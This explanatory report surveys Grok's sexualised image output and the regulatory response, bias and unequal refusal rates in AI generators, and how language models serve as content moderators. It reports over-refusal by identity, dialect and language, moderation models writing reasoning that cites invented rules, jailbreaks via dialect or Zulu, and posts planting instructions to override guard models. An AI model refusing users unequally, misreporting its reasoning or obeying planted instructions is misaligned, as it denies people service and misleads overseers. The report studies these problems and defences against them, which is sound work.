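For the sexualised images, p is 0.65 and the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, so sampling error would change the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000. The estimate for children is much less certain because it is based on only 101 images. The margin on a count that small is roughly twice its square root, or about 20 either way, so the sample is compatible with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000 images. Vergnolle writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which presents the middle of this range as a minimum. Vergnolle also counts every sexualised picture of an apparent child as abuse material, but CCDH's labels can't show whether an image meets the legal definition.

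Labelling mistakes could affect the estimate more than chance. If one in 1,000 of the other 19,899 images were wrongly labelled as showing a child, that would add about 20 false cases, a fifth of the total. Missed cases would lower the estimate. The size of the error depends on how carefully people checked the AI's labels, and people also find it hard to judge whether someone in a synthetic image is 17 or 19.

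CCDH also had no data on consent. Its sample contained Grok's output but not the prompts or original photos, so CCDH couldn't distinguish an altered photo of a stranger from a picture of an invented person or one that someone requested of themselves. Its "sexualised" category included swimwear and underwear as well as nudity. The 3 million is therefore not a count of non-consensual deepfakes, although MLex presented it as one in a headline. The figure also leaves out everything people made on Grok's website and app, so in that respect it is too low. The French nonprofit AI Forensics examined 800 items recovered from there and described almost 10% as photorealistic sexual activity involving people who looked very young.

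In a separate analysis of 525,000 images, The New York Times (2026) concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. With so many images, sampling error can't explain the gap between 41% and CCDH's 65%. Much of the gap is probably because the Times used a conservative method and counted only women, whereas CCDH included men and children.

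The estimates are closer than their totals suggest because they cover different numbers of days. The Times' figure works out at 200,000 images a day and CCDH's at about 273,000. A third analysis, covering 24 hours from January 5, found 6,700 an hour, or about 161,000 a day, which was 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake websites combined. Grok was very likely posting well over 100,000 sexualised images a day.

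The number of images showing children is less certain. AI Forensics examined 20,000 images from the week ending January 1 and found 30 that showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. That is under a third of CCDH's count from a sample of the same size, though the dates and definitions differ.

Elon Musk said on January 14 that he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok: "Literally zero." Read strictly, this doesn't contradict CCDH, because his denial covers only naked images, while CCDH's count would include a child in a bikini. His statement is harder to reconcile with what AI Forensics found on Grok's website and app, which Wired had reported a week earlier.

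### Investigations of X and xAI

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026. All three restored access within about three weeks, and at least Malaysia and the Philippines did so after promises of new safeguards. French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend. By March, Irish police had 244 open investigations, about half of them into child abuse material. Victims, including three teenagers from Tennessee, have sued in the United States. In June, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

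In the EU, the main law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services. On January 26, the European Commission, which enforces these duties for the largest platforms, opened an investigation into whether X had done so for Grok. It is also examining whether X should have submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

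X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok as a risk. One describes child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread on X as a "low risk item". After studying the legal and technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and belonged in the reports either way. X might defend the omission by treating Grok as a separate service. Vergnolle's argument is very strong for the Grok account that posted pictures in X's threads, but less obvious for a separate app.

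The Commission had not announced a result by early December. Its 120 million euro fine against X concerned blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to have a court annul that fine. Vergnolle expects American pressure to affect the Grok case too, and asks what rules Europe could enforce against disinformation if it can't act on child abuse images, the most clearly illegal content.

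Britain's regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and a week later opened its own case under the Online Safety Act into how X handled the images. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open. In February Ofcom decided that xAI, which developed the model, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, and announced that it would test Grok on X using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact, provides search or produces pornography. A chatbot can therefore create a harmful image without the Act clearly applying to it.

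On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case by setting aside the duties concerning children's exposure to harmful content. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had corrected it. The change let Ofcom concentrate on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child abuse material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contains no findings yet, but Ofcom promises another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

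### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban extends to systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

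An MEP who helped to negotiate the law called it an "outright ban" on nudification apps, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for products made for nudification, but general-purpose generators come under a conditional rule, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider breaks this rule if the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent that output and correct reported misuse. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection among the safeguards. An organisation or professional that merely uses such a system breaks the ban only by using it to produce the forbidden output.

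A generator that undressed people on plain request, as Grok did in January, would be very unlikely to meet this standard. Jailbreaks are harder to judge. Providers must take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account, and a prompt that has circulated for months is surely foreseeable, but the law requires only reasonable safeguards. The duty to correct reported misuse would also make it risky to answer a report like Mindgard's with only an automated message, at least if the report concerned fake nudes of real people. Mindgard's pictures of invented adults fall outside the ban because they show no identifiable person.

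The ban may also miss much of what Grok produced. On a natural reading of its terms, a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini shows neither her intimate parts nor a sexually explicit act. Canadian MPs faced the same difficulty with a criminal law on intimate images and amended it in the spring to include "nearly nude" pictures. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the EU ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines could clarify which images the ban covers.

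Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. But the DSA's risk duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, whereas the ban also covers standalone apps and small websites whose sole function is to undress people in images. Although the legal case against those websites is easier to make, enforcement may be harder because an operator outside Europe can ignore a fine more easily than X can.

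On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which did the analysis, counted more than 38 million visits to the ten sites worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. A check on the first day can't show how well the ban will work. A week before the ban took effect, however, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about what they are doing to stop the spread of these tools.

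## Stereotypes and unequal treatment in generated content

An image generator that draws a woman every time it is asked for a nurse is producing a stereotype, even though neither the request nor any single picture breaks a rule. Service is unequal when two users ask for the same thing and one gets a refusal or a worse answer because of who they are, how they write or where they live. Harmful output can also harm mostly one group, as it did when people used Grok to digitally undress people in photos, mainly women. A generator can have one of these faults without the others, so a test for one can miss the rest.

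### How bias gets into a generator

The web text used in pretraining contains both open racism and subtler kinds, such as parodies of how Black Americans speak. Filtering the text can add further bias. Research summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. As few as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets contain the dialect.

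Human ratings are another source of bias, because a reward model learns the raters' prejudices along with their good judgement. Haq and Saldías cite tests in which reward models often scored texts in African American English lower than equivalents in standard English. The operator's instructions matter too, because a system prompt instruction to show a varied mix of people applies to every request, including those it doesn't suit.

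Even a model with perfectly representative data could produce stereotypes, because of how it fills in details that the user left out. Suppose 85% of the engineers in its training data are men. If the model always chooses the most typical case, 100% of its engineers will be men. Researchers measure this loss of variety with entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is each group's share of the output. For two groups, an even split gives 1, a split of 85 to 15 gives 0.61, and a model that always picks the same group gets 0.

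Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, used this measure on more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary American workers. They asked four language models to write profiles of people in 41 occupations and to choose a gender and an ethnicity for each person. In US workforce statistics, the occupations had an average gender entropy of 0.66. The models' averages ranged from 0.15 for Mistral-medium to 0.45 for Gemini 2.5. In the typical occupation, Mistral and DeepSeek V3.1 gave every worker the same gender.

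The models distorted race in a less familiar way. Averaged across occupations, they underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic and Asian workers. Because Black workers make up a much smaller share of the workforce than white workers, the 9-point shortfall left them nearly absent from many jobs. The study used only one prompt wording, and others could change these numbers. Still, four models from three countries all underrepresented Black workers, which suggests a common cause such as similar training data.

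### Paired prompts

Testers check whether a model treats groups differently by writing the same request twice and changing only the group mentioned. For example, a tester might send a chatbot each of 200 harmless requests twice, once as a user who mentions being white and once as a user who mentions being Black.

| | Answers the Black user | Refuses the Black user |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the white user | 166 | 18 |
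| Refuses the white user | 6 | 10 |

The chatbot refuses the Black user 28 times (14%) and the white user 16 times (8%), a gap of 6 points. The evidence for bias comes from the 24 requests where the outcome changed with the user's race, of which 18 were refused only for the Black user and 6 only for the white user. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The 6-point gap understates how often the outcome changed with the user's race, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

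Google researchers adapted this idea to images in 2023. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, proposed that for any prompt x and its paired version x′, the rates of harmful output should satisfy

r(x) − r(x′) ≤ e

where e is the largest gap the operator will accept. They generated 40,904 images and simulated a filter that blocked the 5% with the highest scores for sexual content. When the prompt named no gender, the filter blocked 4.8% of the pictures showing only feminine-looking people and 3.1% of those showing only masculine-looking people. With matched prompts, such as one for a female doctor in an office and one for a male doctor, the gap reversed, to 1.2% for the feminine versions and 2.4% for the masculine ones.

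These results are compatible because an open prompt leaves unspecified both who appears and how they are shown, while a paired prompt specifies who appears. A developer who ran only the paired test would have missed the filter's heavier effect on pictures of women. Most sexual material had already been removed from the generator's training data, so even the blocked pictures were probably mild. The method remains more useful than the specific figures.

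Hao and colleagues also found that prompts seeking sexual content produced mostly images of women, while prompts seeking violence produced mostly images of men. Adding more women to every kind of image would have reduced the overall male majority but increased the female majority in sexual images.

In a paired test on text in 2026, Haq and Saldías gave two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions the user mentioned being a Black, white or Singaporean man. Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white.

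The researchers blame safety filters triggered by identity terms, but their own counts make this doubtful. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures to respond properly, only 38 were outright policy refusals. Nearly all the others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The Black user got 630 of these, so the service was unequal, though the cause is unclear.

Other versions of the prompt left out the self-description and used African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. Haq and Saldías call the resulting drop in refusals a "dialect jailbreak", but most of the drop came from leaving out the self-description. African American English produced 116 evasions, compared with 95 for standard English without a self-description, though Singlish produced only 16. The dialect prompts also tended to get blunter answers. When asked about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models referred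 vaguely to "legal trouble" with users who stated a minority identity, but mentioned his conviction and prison term to users who wrote in dialect.

### Who appears in pictures and videos

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether image generators become less stereotyped as developers release new versions. They used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. Software that judged apparent gender classified 76.4% of the people as men. Women's share was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the American workforce, depending on the model. Nearly half of US scientists are women, but only 1–18% of the generated scientists were.

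The share of men was 77% in the two oldest models, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. All four are older open models, and Gupta and Brown ran them at a lower resolution than the newer two were designed for, which may have affected the comparison. Their small sample from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, 100 pictures of five occupations, had fewer men than the open models produced for the same occupations.

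Newer commercial generators also have strong defaults, which can differ between models. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) asked two of them for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", 400 times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. Small changes in wording greatly affected the OpenAI model, which drew men for 99.2% of the requests for "a human being" but only 27.5% of those for "someone". Both companies presumably train on a lot of similar web imagery, so their opposite defaults suggest that how they select data and tune their models matters a lot.

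The software classified 96.4% of all the people as white. This figure is less reliable than the ones for gender. Balestrio separately measured skin colour and found a wider range of tones in Gemini's pictures than in OpenAI's, yet the software labelled none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's pictures as Black or Asian.

Stereotypes also appear in generated video. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) made 3,660 short videos with OpenAI's Sora and used an image-recognition model to measure how closely each set resembled videos of men, women, Black people and white people. Across 17 occupations, the strength of the association with men had a correlation of 0.93 with men's share of the real workforce. The equivalent correlation for white people was 0.83. The order of the occupations in Sora's videos was therefore close to their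 order in the real workforce, but this doesn't mean that the proportions were right. Even videos of jobs stereotypically associated with Black workers resembled videos of white people slightly more than videos of Black people.

### Dialect prejudice

Users seldom tell a chatbot their race, but their writing can suggest it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that language models reacted to such hints. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, added unpaired tweets in each dialect, and asked 12 models about the writers without mentioning race.

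The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, so the results are evidence of an association in the models but don't predict real sentences.

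When the researchers asked the same models explicitly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. Training on human ratings had improved these explicit answers but left the models' reaction to dialect unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues argue convincingly that raters recognise open racism and mark it down, but that common rating datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

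Newer models than those in that study show the same prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, and had them rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three rated the African American English versions worse on nearly every trait. The differences were mostly small to moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, and larger when it rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger side by side. The larger bias in comparisons matters for any product that ranks people's writing, because ranking involves comparison.

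Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the side-by-side ratings even worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models respond more favorably when race is explicit. But the two tests differ, because Hofmann's team named a group of people and Kondapally's named a dialect. A model may have learned not to insult African Americans but still treat their dialect as bad English.

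Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. In side-by-side ratings, it widened the gap for more traits than it narrowed.

### Refusals by language and place

The largest study of unequal refusals, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, covers languages and countries and was presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues wrote 1,118 statements and questions on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally unsafe subjects, translated them into 13 languages and sent a selection to 15 models. They reached the online models through connections in 12 countries. Software sorted the more than 700,000 replies into outright refusals, softened answers (evasive, incomplete, misleading or full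 of warnings) and ordinary answers.

Restrictions varied by language. The models softened 24.9% of their answers in Zulu and 14.3% in German, but German had the highest refusal rate, at 13.3%. Counting both, the models restricted 33.8% of answers in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on too little Zulu to identify what is acceptable, and so default to caution. In 2023, however, other researchers had used Zulu to get harmful answers out of GPT-4. Too little training data in a language could cause both problems, since a model that processes the language poorly will misclassify both harmless and harmful requests.

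The study counted a reply as "softened" if it withheld information, but also if it disagreed with a user who wrote that gay people were a burden on society. Many people would call that disagreement a good answer, so the rates for hate speech in particular shouldn't be read as a measure of censorship.

The effect of location is harder to establish. Connections from Russia had the highest overall rate of restriction, 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there, so the Russian figure comes from a different mix of models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most restrictive of the 15. Comparisons within one model are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted over 50% of its replies to statements about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. The researchers didn't repeat each query to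 measure how much replies varied by chance.

The choice of model often mattered more than the place. On statements about religion in China, DeepSeek's online service restricted 41.4% of its replies and GPT-4o mini 1.7%. Across all subjects, DeepSeek softened 26.8% of answers online and 23.2% when the researchers ran the downloadable version themselves, which suggests that the company adds controls to its service. (The paper's abstract reverses this comparison, but the detailed results support the higher online rate.)

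### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, some of the pictures that Google's Gemini chatbot generated of German soldiers from the Second World War showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers and for popes had similar results. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and a request for a footballer, for example, shouldn't always produce the same type of person. It had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first for paying users.

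Audits of Stable Diffusion show that the original problem was real. The correction failed because it pushed in one direction regardless of what the user had asked for, and later systems have similar trouble. When Sun and colleagues told Sora in their prompts to avoid bias, its videos associated engineering and other male-dominated jobs less strongly with men, but nursing and primary school teaching even more strongly with women. Videos of janitors and postal workers, which had leaned towards showing white people, now leaned towards showing Black people.

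Van der Linden and colleagues found signs of overcorrection in text too. Gemini 2.5 portrayed 85% of software developers as women, compared with 20% in the real workforce, but 99.9% of housekeepers as Hispanic. They attribute the first result to tuning for diversity, which is plausible, though outsiders can't confirm it. If they are right, the tuning affected some stereotypes but not others.

### The world, the request or an ideal

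The Gemini pictures exposed a disagreement about what a generator should show. One view is that its output should mirror the world. Anyone can check such output against statistics, and the company doesn't have to decide what society ought to look like. Pictures of scientists would also include far more women than Stable Diffusion's do. But someone still has to choose which population to mirror, since American workforce figures may be wrong for a user in India. Consistent mirroring can also seem unjust. In van der Linden and colleagues' comparison, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same occupation, while three of the four models typically gave both the same salary. To mirror that gap, the models would have to give women lower salaries, which few people would want.

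Others think the generator should follow the user's request as closely as possible, because users know what a picture is for. A teacher who asks for soldiers of 1943, for example, needs accurate ones. By this standard, Gemini failed simply because it did not follow users' requests. But most requests leave a lot unspecified, which is a weakness of this view. A user who types "a doctor" has not asked for a man, a woman or an even mix, but the generator still has to depict someone.

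The argument for generating pictures that show an ideal, such as equal numbers of men and women in a profession, is based on how pictures affect the people who see them. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to imagine themselves in a profession where they saw nobody like them. A popular generator produces enormous numbers of pictures, so its defaults could reinforce the inequality they reflect. If eight of ten pictures show only men, Hao and colleagues suggested discarding three of the eight at random and generating replacements until the set is balanced. Critics can fairly ask who chose the ideal, and a balanced set of engineers would also hide how few engineers are women.

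These views conflict less than the argument over Gemini suggested. A generator can follow everything the request states or clearly implies, including the historical setting, and choose between reflecting the world as it is and reflecting an ideal only for details left open. Sometimes both standards lead to the same result. When a user asks for "a human being", both call for roughly equal numbers of men and women, because about half of all human beings are women. GPT Image 1.5 drew a man 99.2% of the time in response to that request.

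## How a language model judges a user's post

A language model that moderates posts has to fill in whatever the rules leave open, just as an image generator fills in whatever a request leaves open. Suppose a forum bans threats, and a user writes, "My brother ate my leftovers again. I'm going to kill him." The forum's software puts the post and the rule into one prompt and asks the model whether the post breaks the rule. The model returns a score or a written verdict, and the forum's thresholds determine what happens to the post.

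### From a post to a score

Google's guard model ShieldGemma has one of the simplest designs. *ShieldGemma* (2024) includes the model's training prompt, which consists of an instruction to act as a policy expert, the text to be judged, one rule and a question about whether the text violates that rule. The model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No".

ShieldGemma's score compares the probabilities of those two words as the first token of the answer:

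score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. T and α are settings that move the score towards 0.5 when raised, making it look less confident. The developers used T = 1 and α = 0 in their tests, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives the leftovers post 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", with the remaining 0.1 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. Raising T to 2 would lower it to 0.59, and raising α to 0.1 instead would lower it to 0.64. When α is 0, changing T doesn't affect which of two posts scores higher, so it can't make the model better at telling threats from jokes.

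The prompt also asks the model to reason step by step after its "Yes" or "No", but this can't improve the score, which depends only on the first token. ShieldGemma covers six kinds of harm with a separate rule for each, and the developers take the highest score as the overall result.

### From a score to an action

A score is easiest to use if it is calibrated, which means that about 70% of the posts scoring 0.7 really do break the rule. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company calibrates the scores of its free moderation service in this way. An operator with calibrated scores can work out a threshold from how bad it considers each kind of mistake:

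threshold = cost of a wrong removal / (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a missed violation)

If a forum thinks that missing a real threat is four times as bad as removing a joke, it should act on any score above 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If it thinks that wrongly removing a post for swearing is four times as bad as missing a post that breaks the swearing rule, the threshold for that rule should be 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 for every rule makes sense only if both mistakes always matter equally.

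OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Moderation*, gives the example of a frame from a war film. The service scores it 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flags only the first. A film forum might reasonably ignore both scores, while a children's site might act on both. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that they may have to adjust their thresholds when it upgrades the model, because the same post could then get a different score. By June 2026 the model hadn't been upgraded for some time, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, published that month, still describes the version from September 2024.

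### Five guard models compared

The main guard models differ most in whether the operator can change the rules.

| Guard model | What it judges | What it returns | Can the operator change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Text, or text with images | "Safe" or "unsafe", plus the categories violated | Yes, by editing the category list in the prompt |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text and images | A flag and a score for each of 13 categories | No, only the thresholds |
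| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | A request to a chatbot and the answer | Three yes-or-no verdicts | No |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Text | A probability for each rule | Yes, by rewriting the rule in the prompt |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Text | Reasoning, followed by a verdict | Yes, by supplying any written policy |

Meta's researchers designed Llama Guard from the start to accept edited rules. When training the first version, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) took some harmful examples, deleted the violated category from the list in the prompt, and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to judge by the rules in the prompt rather than by a general sense of what is harmful. The operator can also turn its verdict into a score by reading the probability of the first token, as with ShieldGemma.

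Llama Guard 4 is the latest version of Llama Guard, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It works best in English and can't classify an image without text. Its default categories describe what "AI models should not create", and one of them covers specialised medical, legal or financial advice. That category may suit a chatbot, but a health forum that used the default list unedited could lose many of its most useful posts.

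OpenAI's service has a similar gap with images. Its hate and harassment categories apply only to text, so an image sent on its own scores 0 on both, even if it is a racist meme. The quality of the text scores also varies by category. OpenAI reports an AUPRC, a measure that is 1 for a model that ranks every violating item above every harmless one, of 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the difference could come from how common each category was in the test data, because rarer categories tend to get lower values.

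WildGuard's design suits chatbots better than forums. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) aimed to detect over-refusal as well as harm, which a verdict on harm alone can't do. If a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a refusal and a helpful answer are both harmless. WildGuard distinguishes them with a separate verdict on refusals, which has no use when the text is somebody's post. *ShieldGemma* criticises WildGuard for returning verdicts without probabilities, which leaves the operator no threshold to adjust. But the Allen Institute released the model openly, so anyone who runs it themselves could calculate a score from its token probabilities.

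*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's successor to ShieldGemma for images. Developers' published accuracy figures for all these models are hard to compare. Inan and colleagues point out that each model follows its own list of harms, so a test built on one list puts models trained on another at a disadvantage.

### Models that reason about a policy

A classifier trained on labelled examples does not receive the policy behind the labels, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The gpt-oss-safeguard model, which anyone can download, takes the policy as input each time it classifies a text and writes out its reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews. Since March 2026, OpenAI has also offered ready-made policies for protecting teenagers (*Helping developers build safer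 AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. The models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every judgement was right, which lowers the scores. A model that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time would get all seven right only 48% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing models. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal equivalent of gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 52.2%.

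OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. For some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of all its computing on safety reasoning. For subjects such as self-harm, it first runs a small, fast classifier that finds nearly everything relevant, then uses Safety Reasoner to examine only the content the classifier flags.

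The written reasoning can help a moderator see why the model flagged a post, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content, such as rules that aren't in the policy. A platform that copied it into a notice to the user could cite a rule the platform doesn't have.

Several models from 2026 are designed to keep the flexibility and reduce the delay. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard gives its decision in the first token and writes an explanation only on request, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). An operator can adjust its built-in categories or add new ones by putting a policy in the prompt, using the template in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026). The model in *SingGuard* (2026) has a fast mode, a slow mode that goes through the rules one by one, and a hybrid mode that stops after a quick verdict if the model is confident. Its developers also trained it to keep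 the quick verdict from biasing the later reasoning. The model in *LPG* (2026) considers the writer's intent, selects the rules that seem relevant, checks only those, and lists the numbers of any rules the text breaks.

### Policy as prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to moderation by a language model that reads the platform's rules in its prompt. When the platform edits a rule, the change applies from the next post, and the platform doesn't have to relabel its old examples, a task the Spotify researchers consider often impractical.

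A weakness of putting the policy in a prompt is that the model may also react to changes in wording or format that don't alter the rule. A few bad examples make little difference to a model trained on thousands, but a prompt has no such redundancy. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 users' requests for music playlists, which moderators had labelled as acceptable or as breaking a particular rule. They gave GPT-4o mini the same policy in several styles. The model was most accurate when the policy had bullet points and sections, and least accurate when it was wordy.

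Two other versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%. But they made different mistakes, so some users' requests would have passed under one version and failed under the other. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would miss this change. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent, but an operator can find out only by running both versions of a prompt on the same posts. Reddit's Rules Hub helps by letting moderators try a rule on old posts first.

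Adding detail to the policy improved accuracy on average, though the improvement varied by rule. But when Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and hateful uses of slurs to the prompt, the definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

Policy as prompt also makes it harder to work out who is responsible for a mistake. The fault could lie in the rule, in the way an engineer phrased it or in the model. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it. They also worry that platforms will come to prefer rules that models can apply easily, even when a vaguer rule would serve users better.

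Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a platform's policy is only one layer of instructions, and that the model's developer may have added others that take priority. This matters most for a platform that rents access to a general-purpose model. A platform that runs an open model controls the whole prompt, though it still depends on how the developer trained the model.

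Neumann and colleagues' stronger argument concerns communities with volunteer moderators, who learn where a rule fails by applying it and arguing over hard cases. If a model applies the rule instead, the moderators may lose the experience they need to improve it. The researchers conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for removing a post. This seems too strict for obvious spam, as long as users can appeal to a person, but it is much more persuasive for posts whose meaning depends on the community.

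### Posts that mislead the model

The model reads the rule and the post as parts of one text, so users can mislead it by disguising what a post means or by including text that looks like an instruction. Defenders keep the rule and the post separate where they can. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a layout for gpt-oss-safeguard that puts the policy in the developer's block and the content in the user's block, which has lower priority. OpenAI trained the model to follow this order of priority, but in one test where a user's message tried to override a higher-priority instruction, the larger version resisted the override 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. Platforms can add separate detectors for planted instructions, such as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, and tools that coordinate several guard models, such as LlamaFirewall, described in SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection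 Tools*. They can also train models on known tricks and have people review doubtful cases.

### Do models apply the rule they are given?

A model could ignore the policy, judge every post by a general sense of harm and still do well on most tests, because most harmful posts break several rules at once. In September 2026, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested for this by giving models the same text under different rules. They used three:

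- The wording rule forbids strongly offensive language but allows mild, joking or quoted uses.
- The intent rule forbids text whose author supports or encourages harm.
- The instructions rule forbids text that contains usable methods or details for causing harm.

A question about how to kill someone and escape punishment breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule, because it asks for a method without giving one. Llama 3.1 70B labeled it unsafe under both rules. The model also classified a question about which piracy websites to avoid as breaking the instructions rule, apparently because the question mentioned piracy.

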